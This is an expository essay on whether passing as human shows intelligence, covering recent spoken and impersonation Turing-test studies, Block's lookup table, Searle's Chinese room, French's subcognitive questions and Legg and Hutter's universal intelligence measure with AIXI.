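Turing kept voices out of his game, but Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) included them in *Human or Machine?*. They tested nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a person and answer aloud, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Volunteers recorded conversations with the systems in a studio, most lasting between 20 and 60 seconds. On a game website, 397 people then listened to recordings and made 2,968 judgements about whether the second speaker was human.

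No system came close to passing. Depending on the system, listeners took the machine for a human between 7% and 31% of the time. They recognised real humans as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The choice of recordings should have helped the machines. The researchers discarded those in which a system admitted to being an AI, and also many human conversations in which the speakers interrupted each other, since the machines could not yet do that.

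To find out what revealed the systems as machines, Li and colleagues had people rate the recordings on 18 features. The systems came close to human speakers in logical coherence and in remembering what had been said. They did much worse on rhythm, intonation and stress, and they rarely hesitated or audibly drew breath. They were also too formal and too agreeable. For example, a system might call someone's plan to spend five days in Korea "absolutely amazing". The systems failed even though they followed the conversation well, which is further evidence that such tests measure humanlikeness. Li and colleagues collected the judgements by mid-September 2025, so the results are a poor guide to voice systems released since.

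Imitating a particular person is harder in another way, because the interrogator may know that person well. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to impersonate one of themselves, gave it access to ten years of that author's messages, and used the author's friends and colleagues as interrogators. The system won seven of its 20 rounds against the real author. In ten other rounds it competed against a friend who was also impersonating the author, and it won seven. These results are consistent with the system being more convincing than a friend but less convincing than the author. However, neither result is distinguishable from chance, and both concern a single person.

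The interrogator's knowledge can matter. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a separate project, also based on one person's private messages, in which the imitations did far better with strangers than with acquaintances. Even strangers can draw on shared experience. Segersven and Henttonen mention a Turing test among rock climbers in which the model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

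### Machines as judges

A machine can also judge whether its partner is human. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, are a familiar example. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* notes that people often call them a "reverse Turing test". Researchers have also tried AI systems as judges of conversations and other human behaviour, and the results depend heavily on training.

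Li and colleagues asked nine general-purpose AI models to classify their recordings. The models averaged 45% accuracy and the best reached 63%, compared with 73% for people. Several models classified nearly every recording as human. GPT-4o's audio version recognised 96% of the human conversations but only 27% of those between a person and a machine. About two thirds of the test recordings contained machine speech, so a judge that answered "machine" every time would have scored 67%, higher than any of the nine.

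The researchers then trained their own judge, which rates a recording on the same 18 features and combines the ratings to reach a verdict. It was right 96% of the time. It also identified 93% of a set of synthetic conversations of a kind it had not been trained on.

Simple methods also work on text. For image captions, Zhang and colleagues trained a basic statistical classifier that saw only the words, not the image. It recognised 72% of human captions and 83% of machine captions, while people recognised 67% and 46%. For conversations, a similar classifier read one sentence at a time and identified more machines than people did, even though people read the whole exchange. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, who had no training. When the researchers trained the classifiers on only the handful of examples that people could practise on, people did better on captions and about equally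 well on conversations. The conversation classifiers also did slightly worse than people on sentences from models that were not in their training data.

In the conversation task, the chatbot Blenderbot was the hardest machine for people to detect and the easiest to detect with the classifier. When two copies of Blenderbot talked to each other, people judged them human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they did actual humans. A machine can therefore pass as human with human judges and still leave statistical traces in nearly everything it writes.

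### What the experiments have not tried

None of these experiments combined long games with expert interrogators who had money at stake. Jones and Bergen suggest that future experiments use games of an hour or more, experts in AI or psychology, payment for correct verdicts, and practice with feedback. Other researchers have tried some of these. The Finnish games were long but contained few questions, and the participants' only reward was a chance to win a €50 gift card. Wellyanto and colleagues paid for correct verdicts in their games between humans. Zhang and colleagues gave some judges feedback, which improved their accuracy slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

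The evidence is mixed on whether expertise in AI helps judges tell machines from people. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts, who were better than other people at recognising machine answers but no better at recognising human ones. In the speech test, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. Jones and Bergen found no such effect, but they relied on laypeople's accounts of their own knowledge.

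Cost is probably one reason none of these studies used long games with paid experts. Jones and Bergen got 1,023 verdicts from at most 85 hours of five-minute games. Under the rules of Kapor and Kurzweil's bet, 85 hours would produce about ten verdicts.

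## Whether passing as human shows intelligence

Jones and Bergen concluded that their test measures humanlikeness, not intelligence directly. It may still measure intelligence indirectly, if only an intelligent machine could seem human under questioning. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, sets out the argument from passing to intelligence in roughly these steps:

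1. If a machine passes a Turing test, it gives sensible replies to a sequence of questions.
2. If a machine gives sensible replies to a sequence of questions, it is intelligent.
3. Therefore, if a machine passes a Turing test, it is intelligent.

"Intelligent" here means able to think or reason at all, not cleverer than others. Replies are "sensible" if a judge can't tell them from a person's. Almost everyone who rejects the conclusion rejects premise 2, which has two different readings.

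### Definition or evidence

On one reading, premise 2 defines intelligence as replying sensibly. Shieber compares intelligence, on this view, to fluency in Italian. It makes no sense to say that someone who has just chatted for an hour in perfect Italian is only faking fluency. Opponents think intelligence is more like a bad cold. Someone can fake the symptoms without being ill, because a cold is an infection, which coughing alone doesn't show.

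On the other reading, sensible replies are evidence of intelligence, and the argument becomes:

1. The machine has replied sensibly to a wide range of questions.
2. The best explanation is that it is intelligent.
3. Therefore, it is probably intelligent.

The philosopher James Moor proposed a version of this in 1976. As Shieber recounts, Moor regarded the test as "a source of good inductive evidence", which later evidence could overturn. Douglas Stalker replied that a machine's success was better explained by its following a computational procedure. Moor answered that intelligence explained the success at least as well. Moor seems to be right. ELIZA also follows a computational procedure, so that alone can't explain why one program passes the test and another doesn't. The two explanations are also compatible, just as "her neurons fired" is compatible with "she worked it out".

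Passing as human can be read as a definition of intelligence or as evidence of it, and the two readings are open to different objections. The definition fails if an unintelligent thing could conceivably pass, even if nobody could ever build it. The inference from evidence can withstand such far-fetched cases but not common ones, such as interrogators who are easily fooled. Turing offered his game as a criterion, not a definition, so objections to the definition don't refute his position.

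### Block's lookup table

The most famous counterexample to the definition comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block first repairs the definition so that his counterexample doesn't depend on a minor fault. One such fault is the reliance on human judges, who might reject an intelligent machine for its mechanical style or accept a mindless one. He therefore supposes that somebody has defined "sensible" without relying on judges. Intelligence is then the capacity to reply sensibly to anything an interrogator might type. He says "capacity" so that the definition also covers paralysed people, and a clever machine that thinks it is better off acting stupid.

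Philosophers already had good objections to defining mental states by behaviour. Pain isn't just a tendency to wince and groan, for example, because a good actor can do both without being in pain. This objection doesn't obviously work for intelligence, because it is hard to see how anything could fake intelligence perfectly, whatever it was asked, without being intelligent.

Block's machine is meant to pass as human without being intelligent. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is finite, because there are only so many strings of letters that anyone can type in that time. A large, clever and very well-funded team goes through them all and keeps those in which the machine's side is sensible throughout. To make the replies convincing, the team answers as one particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine stores the resulting list. When the interrogator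 types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the interrogator types again, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything the interrogator can type, so it satisfies the definition. But it only looks up its replies, and Block concludes that it has the intelligence of a toaster. Engine B, the chess engine that could only replay ten games from a table, was a small version of this machine. One unfamiliar move would expose engine B, but no question would expose Block's machine because the team has already answered them all.

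Block argues that if programmers give a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, its intelligence is its own, much as a child's intelligence is its own and not its parents'. This is his reply to the objection that every program owes its intelligence to its programmers. The lookup machine is different, because when it makes a clever pun, someone on the team has already thought of that pun for that exact conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's chess is brilliant, but it stops being evidence of his own brilliance once we learn where the moves come from.

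Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He doesn't think the processing has to resemble ours. If Martians behaved like us but their minds worked on different principles, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. The lookup machine isn't intelligent because its processing is far too simple, although Block admits he can't say exactly what it would need.

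The table would be enormous. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and a conversation of 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The team could save space by arranging the replies in a branching tree, with only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, but the interrogator's choices would still multiply. The tree would need 10¹⁵ replies to the first question, 10³⁰ to the second and 10⁶⁰ to the fourth. Even if each reply took up only one bit, and a cubic centimetre could hold a trillion bits, the replies to the fourth question would fill about 700 trillion times the volume of the Sun. If the interrogator had only a thousand sentences to choose from at each turn, the tree would still need 10¹²⁰ replies to the 40th question.

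Block thinks it doesn't matter whether the machine could be built, because a claim about what intelligence is has to hold in every conceivable case. This is a good argument against defining intelligence as the ability to pass the test. It doesn't stop a pass from being evidence of intelligence, because if nobody can build the machine, an interrogator doesn't have to rule it out.

He also suggests a variant that someone might be able to build, which combines a modest tree of stored replies with some of ELIZA's tricks. This might be enough because real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine could do as well as most of them without a perfect reply to everything. The variant is only a suggestion, but it is a stronger objection to the evidence reading than the full table is.

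### Why a table would run out

Shieber agrees with Block that a lookup machine is conceivable, and therefore that passing doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that a short conversation is enough to rule out such a machine in practice.

Each additional bit of information doubles the number of possible conversations. A complete table for conversations of *n* bits needs about 2ⁿ entries, so a machine that can store *S* bits can cover only about log₂ *S* bits of conversation. Shieber estimates the largest possible *S* by supposing that the accessible universe stores one bit in every volume about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, the smallest that could plausibly hold one. The total is less than 10²⁰⁰ bits, enough to cover about 670 bits of conversation by his rounding. English carries about five bits per word, so the table would cover around 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even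 if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would cover only about 800 words.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, then considers how long a lookup machine would take to fetch a reply. A table as large as the universe would be useless, because most of its answers would take billions of years to arrive. Given the speed of light, no lookup machine of any size could last more than about 27 seconds in a Turing test. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits per cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

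The same arithmetic applies to a real language model. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits. A lookup table of that size could cover only 43 bits of conversation, or about nine words. LLaMa fooled many interrogators in 15-minute games, so it can't have relied on a complete table of conversations.

A machine that passes as human could still have memorised answers to common questions. Shieber deals with this by borrowing from interactive proofs in computer science, in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering randomly chosen challenges that a bluffer would probably get wrong. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible sequences of questions. If an interrogator draws *k* sequences at random, the probability that the machine does well on more than 75% of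 them is less than e^(−*k*/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the questions are drawn at random. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, so their questions were far from a random sample of everything one can ask in English. A machine that could talk about little besides jobs, weekends and the weather would have met few questions that could expose it. Shieber warns of the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to subjects that the program handles well. Someone who reads only the transcript can't tell that this has happened, so he thinks the test fully convinces only the person who asks the questions. An interrogator can avoid this problem by asking about unusual things.

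Block is still right that intelligence can't just be the ability to reply sensibly, since an unintelligent thing could conceivably have that ability. Shieber also needs a new premise, that any machine that replies sensibly without an exponentially large store is intelligent. Block had already considered such an amendment and pointed out that it accepts psychologism, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. Shieber answers that behaviour can reveal whether a machine meets the condition. He is probably right, but having no giant table is a very undemanding condition. He claims only to have defeated Block's argument against the test and leaves open whether some other argument succeeds.

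### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argues against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His argument doesn't depend on the program being simple. His example is a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answers questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people infer that he didn't, and the program gives the same answer.

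Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass him more symbols, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. Unknown to him, he is receiving questions about a story and returning answers, which are as good as those of a native speaker. His argument is roughly as follows:

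1. By following the rules, the man does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. The man doesn't understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.
4. The same would be true of any other program, so running a program is never enough for understanding.

Searle argues that programs have a syntax but no semantics, because they handle symbols by their shape alone and a symbol's shape does not determine its meaning.

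The best-known response, the systems reply, holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle argues that the system wouldn't understand it either, because it would be just a part of him.

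The last step is weak because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as a house's windows are transparent though the house isn't. Searle anticipates the suggestion that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He also accuses his opponents of begging the question, since their only reason for thinking that the Chinese subsystem understands is that it passes the Turing test, and whether passing is enough is what is in dispute. This complaint is fair, but it applies to Searle too. He relies on the fact that the man isn't aware of understanding Chinese, and according to the systems reply, the man's awareness doesn't show whether the system understands.

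Intuitions about such cases are not very reliable. Block passes on the philosopher William Lycan's warning that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you would see molecules bouncing about and might find it absurd that they had anything to do with that person's experience. Modern programs are also so large that it is hard to be confident about what the process of running one by hand would or wouldn't understand. If the man ran LLaMa at one multiplication per second, a single pass through its 405 billion parameters would take him nearly 13,000 years and produce about one word.

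The outcome of this argument has no bearing on capability, because Searle grants from the start that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. A test of whether the room could summarise a Chinese contract would give the same result whether or not anything in the room understood the contract. Understanding in Searle's sense matters for questions such as whether a machine has a mind or means what it writes. The Chinese room challenges premise 2 if "intelligent" means having thoughts, but if the word means being able to solve problems, the room is intelligent.

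Searle partly accepts the evidence reading. He agrees that if a robot behaved just like a human and we knew nothing more about it, it would be rational and "indeed irresistible" to suppose that it had a mind. He thinks we would drop that supposition once we learned that a program produced the behaviour. In a Turing test everyone knows that the machine runs a program, so for Searle a pass is no evidence of a mind. Moor, by contrast, held that a machine could run a program and be intelligent.

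### French's subcognitive questions

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French accepts that any machine that passed the test would be intelligent. He objects that the test is specifically for human intelligence, so other intelligent beings would fail it.

He relies on what he calls subcognitive questions, which draw on associations that people don't know they have. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* (2001) gives some examples. On a scale from 1 (awful) to 10 (excellent), how good is "Flugly" as the name of a glamorous Hollywood actress, or of an accountant in a W. C. Fields film? How good are banana peels as musical instruments? An encyclopaedia is no help with any of these. The interrogator collects ratings from a number of people before the game and averages them. Both witnesses then answer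 the same questions, and the one whose ratings are further from the averages is the machine.

French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, concludes that no computer could pass a rigorous version of the game unless it had experienced the world as humans do. He thinks the game's questions can even reveal physical differences between the witnesses. He therefore considers the test unfit for measuring intelligence in general. He illustrates the problem with an imaginary Nordic island whose inhabitants know of no flying animals except seagulls. If they tested for flight by checking how closely something resembled a seagull, a helicopter would fail.

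The claim that a computer needs human experience to answer subcognitive questions looks weaker now than when it was made. Turney (2002) replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* that a computer without a body could answer them by using statistics from a large collection of text. Modern language models also learn largely from text, and in Zhang and colleagues' word-association task the judges could barely tell the models' answers from people's. Unlike the judges in French's test, however, these judges had no profile of average human answers to compare with.

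French's scoring rule could identify the human as the machine. One person's ratings differ from the average, but a machine might learn to predict the average itself, and its ratings would then be closer to the profile than the human witness's.

French's more general point doesn't depend on what language models can do. A machine that had learned physics and engineering but nothing about Hollywood could be highly intelligent, yet it would lose the game in minutes. He doubts that anyone can repair the test, because physical, subcognitive and cognitive abilities are so entangled in humans. He recommends looking instead at abilities such as categorising, generalising, making analogies and learning.

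### Neither necessary nor sufficient

If intelligent machines can fail and unintelligent ones can fool people, passing as human is neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence. GPT-4.5 is a real example of an intelligent machine failing. It passed with the persona prompt and failed with the minimal one, though its intelligence was the same both times.

Real machines that pass without intelligence are harder to find. ELIZA is the obvious candidate. Block recalls that the secretary of its author, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But ELIZA failed when interrogators could compare it with a person. Shieber describes a six-line program that would do much better by taking two Turing tests at once and forwarding each interrogator's messages to the other. Each interrogator would be talking to a human, so the program would seem human to both.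 Keeping the tests separate would easily prevent this, but the program shows that the value of a pass depends on the test conditions.

A test that some intelligent machines fail and some unintelligent ones pass can still provide useful evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of intelligent machines would pass and 1% of unintelligent ones would. A pass then multiplies the odds that a machine is intelligent by ten, while a failure multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which barely changes them. French describes this situation, in which the test is too hard for most intelligent machines but a pass is still impressive. Gullible interrogators reduce the test's value more than its difficulty does. If they let through 5% of the unintelligent machines, a pass would only double the odds.

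### The argument that general AI has arrived

In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue from evidence of this kind that it does. They are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. The linguist, Leon Bergen, is not the Bergen of the Turing-test experiments. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

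Chen and colleagues look for increasingly demanding evidence at three levels instead of relying on a single decisive test, as Erika Johnson of UC San Diego explains in an article about their comment. They think we judge people the same way. The lowest level, the "Turing-test level", covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues argue that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that the third isn't necessary for general intelligence because hardly any humans reach it. Their argument is the same kind as Moor's but uses much more evidence, and passing as human is only a small part of that evidence.

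Whether one agrees with Chen and colleagues depends partly on what general intelligence requires. They take humans as the clearest example of it but consider many human characteristics inessential. Someone who thinks a general intelligence must be able to do physical work, as Metaculus' stronger question requires, can accept all their evidence and still disagree. Block's example of paralysed people supports Chen and colleagues, since nobody thinks a person is less intelligent because she can't assemble a model car.

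A more serious disagreement is over whether the same evidence means as much for a machine as for a person. We can infer a good deal about a student's other abilities from an olympiad medal, but that inference relies on a correlation between human abilities that may not hold in machines. Chen and colleagues partly answer this objection by citing many kinds of performance instead of one, but a model could still be surprisingly bad at something nobody has tested. Searle thinks we attribute mental states to dogs and apes both because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because their bodies are made of the same sort of stuff as ours. The second reason doesn't apply to a computer.

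A modern version of Block's objection is that language models echo the people who wrote their training data. Shieber's calculation rules out a complete lookup table, but a model could still do well on a particular exam because it had seen the problems before. Researchers have to check for this on each test, for instance by using problems written after the model was trained.

Chen and colleagues are impatient with sceptics who revise their hypotheses after each new success so that they always predict failure just beyond what machines can currently do. The complaint is reasonable against anyone who sets a task, sees a machine do it and then sets a harder one without saying why. It doesn't apply to Searle, who never predicted that machines would fail. He could make the same argument about a program that reached the superhuman level, so the argument gives no reason to expect a machine to fail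 at any particular task.

The comment is most convincing about what the best models can do in the areas where people have tested them. A person with the same record would certainly count as intelligent. But "human-level general intelligence" also implies that a model's untested abilities are about as good as we would expect from a person with that record, and there is much less evidence for this.

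## Universal intelligence as Legg and Hutter define it

The imitation game can only compare a machine with people. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would also apply to dogs, robots and programs with nothing human about them. They began with ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly from psychologists, and looked for what these had in common. Binet, for example, wrote of "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances", and Robert Sternberg of skill in achieving whatever you want in life. In each definition, an individual deals more or less successfully with an outside situation, which implies a goal. Most also stress learning, which implies that the individual doesn't fully know the situation in advance.

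This is how they arrived at their informal definition, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, stands for the universal intelligence of an agent π. V(π, μ) is how well the agent achieves its goal in the environment μ, and E is the wide range of environments. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) makes simpler environments count more. Nothing in the informal definition corresponds to this weight, so it needs a separate argument.

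### Achieving goals

Formally, an agent is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. An environment is the same kind of rule for the next observation and reward. In the game with two fair coins, the environment gives a player who guesses one head a 1/2 chance of a dollar, and a player who guesses two heads a 1/4 chance.

V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment. An interaction may never end, so the total could be infinite, and which of two agents is ahead may depend on when one stops counting. Legg and Hutter imagine an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 every turn. A second agent explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1.0 every turn. After 100 turns, the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 turns, the second is ahead, 936 to about 900.

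The standard remedy is to discount future rewards by a fixed factor for each turn of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 ten turns away and just over 0.004 at 100 turns. An agent that maximises this discounted total plans only about 20 turns ahead. Legg and Hutter think this is too short-sighted for a universal measure, and any other factor would have the same fault, because some task always needs a longer horizon. Looking five turns ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Each factor would also produce a different measure of intelligence, and Legg and Hutter wanted only one.

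Legg and Hutter therefore admit only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1. V then lies between 0 and 1 in every environment, and no environment can dominate the score simply by offering larger rewards. The timing of rewards in each environment also determines how much early success matters. A chess environment could give 1 for a win and nothing before that, while another could give up to 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, and so on.

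The real world doesn't obviously limit the total reward an agent can receive. Legg and Hutter reply that, strictly speaking, the world doesn't give rewards at all. When someone touches a hot stove, the pain is that person's own interpretation of the event. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent, and the limit would apply to that system. Legg and Hutter include this system in the environment to keep the formula simple.

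### A wide range of environments

E contains every computable environment that respects this limit on rewards. An environment is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities, given unlimited time and memory. This includes environments that involve chance, such as a coin flip, because a very short program can output the 1/2 probability of heads even though no program can predict how the coin will land.

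Legg and Hutter wanted the set of environments to be as large as possible, but they left out the incomputable ones. Many of these have no finite description, so nobody could test an agent in them on a computer, and most have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. Leaving them out matters little if the real world is computable. As far as anyone knows it is, including quantum physics, since a quantum computer can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't with enough time. Even if some physical process turned out to be incomputable, computable approximations have worked so well in physics that an agent with a high score would probably still cope.

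Since E is infinite, its members can't all count equally. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a shorter account from 2006, makes this point before it introduces any weights. If every environment had the same positive weight, however small, the weights would add up to infinity.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, and they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string of bits is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a reference machine output that string, however long the program takes to run. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

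Compare two strings of 20 bits:

- 01010101010101010101
- 01101000111010010110

One can describe the first string as "01 ten times". The second string has no obvious pattern, so a program that outputs it probably has to contain the whole string. With only 20 bits this makes little difference, but suppose both strings continued in the same way for a trillion bits. The program for the first would hardly grow, because it would only need a larger number in place of ten. The program for the second would be about a trillion bits long.

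Most strings are like the second one, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than ten bits shorter than *n*, so fewer than one string in a thousand has such a program.

The complexity K of a string depends on the reference machine, but any universal machine can simulate any other when given a translation program. Switching machines therefore adds at most the length of that program to K, whatever the string. Legg and Hutter expect this length to be small for reasonable machines, though they concede that a switch can change which of two agents scores higher.

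Kolmogorov complexity is defined for strings, so Legg and Hutter put all the computable environments on a numbered list and define an environment's complexity as the complexity of its number. This is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes how the environment works.

### Why simpler environments weigh more

An environment of complexity K has a weight of 2^(−K), so each additional bit of complexity halves the weight. On the reference machine, no valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. Universal intelligence is therefore between 0 and 1.

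The argument for these weights is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests often ask for the next number in a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and gives 58 for *k* = 5. We consider 10 the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler. An agent in an unknown environment faces the same problem, since many hypotheses will fit what it has seen so far. Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure of intelligence should reward agents for preferring simpler hypotheses, and giving simple environments more weight has that effect.

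Sensible behaviour is rewarded only on average. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" You keep the note if you answer yes and lose it if you answer no. After a dozen rounds, any sensible person will answer yes every time. Unknown to you, the questioner will shoot you if you say yes in round 13. Someone too dim to spot the pattern might say no and survive, but only by luck. A measure based on this one game would rate the dim player higher. The universal measure also includes simpler games in which the thirteenth round is like the first twelve, and gives them more weight.

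An environment's complexity does not determine its difficulty. An environment with very intricate rules might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter would still assign it a low weight, because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about how an environment works, and the true hypothesis here is long.

One can accept the rest of the definition without accepting the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that justifies the weights. The choice of weights has a large effect on the score, as a small example shows.

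### A toy calculation

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist does perfectly in the most complex one and poorly in the others, while a generalist does moderately well in all three.

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Added to specialist's score | Generalist's reward | Added to generalist's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
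| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.6 | 0.0750 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.0031 | 0.6 | 0.0188 |
| 10 bits | 1/1024 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.6 | 0.0006 |
| Total | | | 0.017 | | 0.094 |

The generalist's score is more than five times the specialist's. With a plain average, the scores would be much closer, at 0.6 and 0.4. The specialist's perfect result in the most complex environment adds less than a tenth as much to its score as its poor result in the simplest one. An agent that earned 0.11 in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the third would still outscore the specialist.

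The chess engine gets a low score for the same reason. Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue, which does extremely well at chess and badly at everything else. Chess has a low weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe. If that program were 1,000 bits long, a perfect record at chess would add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. The engine's total score is close to the intuition that it deserves only a little above zero, but nearly all of that score would come from environments that give some reward whatever the agent does.

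The formula gives a higher score to a specialist in a simple environment. If the toy specialist had been perfect in the 3-bit environment and had earned 0.1 in the other two, its total would have been 0.128, higher than the generalist's. The full measure also gives complex environments low weights. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments of up to about 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

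### From a random agent to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check the definition by ranking some simple agents. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest, apart from agents that try to do badly. It scores above zero because some environments reward every agent, but it can't exploit even the simplest pattern.

Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below an agent that keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action after each observation. The agent picks the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. This is a very basic form of learning, but it works to some extent in a great many environments, whereas Deep Blue can't exploit trivial patterns outside chess.

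The table-keeper fails in an environment that always looks the same and gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. The best strategy is to alternate between "up" and "down", but the table doesn't record the agent's last action. An agent that keeps statistics on the last two turns can learn to alternate, so it ranks higher.

Both agents, however, consider only the next turn's reward, so they earn less than they could in an environment modelled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward. Climbing the ladder earns nothing that turn, but sliding down on the next earns a much larger reward. Over two turns, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting. An agent that adds up its expected rewards for the next two turns will climb, and it ranks above the other two.

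This ordering seems right, though Legg and Hutter argue for it informally rather than prove it. Each of the two learning agents above the table-keeper can exploit every regularity that the agent below it can, and some others. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that with more complex agents, it is usually difficult to establish in theory which has the higher score.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had already defined, ranks highest. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and sets their initial probabilities using the same weights, 2^(−K). As it makes observations, it rules out hypotheses or lowers their probability. On each turn it considers every possible course of action and takes the first step of the one with the highest expected total reward.

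The three toy environments, for example, have weights in the ratio 128 to 32 to 1, so an agent that knew it was in one of them would initially give the simplest a probability of 80%, the next 20% and the most complex less than 1%. Suppose its first observation is impossible in the simplest environment and equally likely in the other two. The probabilities then become 97% for the 5-bit environment and 3% for the 10-bit one. If the best action differs between the two, the agent will usually act as if it were in the 5-bit environment, unless it stands to gain far more in the other.

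AIXI explores without being separately instructed to. Genewein and colleagues explain that it tries an unfamiliar action if it expects the resulting knowledge to bring enough reward later, and that it stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher weighted average reward over all the environments. Genewein and colleagues stress that it doesn't do best in every one. A good chess engine would probably win more of its early games than AIXI, which would still be learning the rules.

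AIXI's optimality under this measure is unsurprising, because Legg and Hutter derived universal intelligence from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI. Better evidence of AIXI's ability comes from proofs they cite, which show that its performance converges to the best possible in many standard classes of problem. However, nobody can build AIXI, because it is incomputable.

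### What it captures that the imitation game does not

Universal intelligence doesn't use people as the standard, so knowledge lowers an agent's score only in environments that reward ignorance. By contrast, even a person can fail an imitation game by knowing too much. Legg and Hutter recall a contest in which a judge decided that a human witness was a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

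The measure also doesn't guarantee humans any particular place on the scale. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but they don't know how well people would do in complex ones. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, and an arbitrary computable environment might be unlike anything a person has seen. They accept that some machine learning algorithms might score about as well as people. Chen and colleagues, who treat humans as the clearest example of general intelligence, could reasonably regard such a result as evidence against the measure.

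Universal intelligence also covers everything from simple adaptive agents to AIXI, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out. The imitation game has a narrower range. Once interrogators can't tell a machine from a person, a more intelligent machine can't do any better, and its extra ability may even give it away. The game can't distinguish between weak systems either, since the random agent and the table-keeper would both lose at once.

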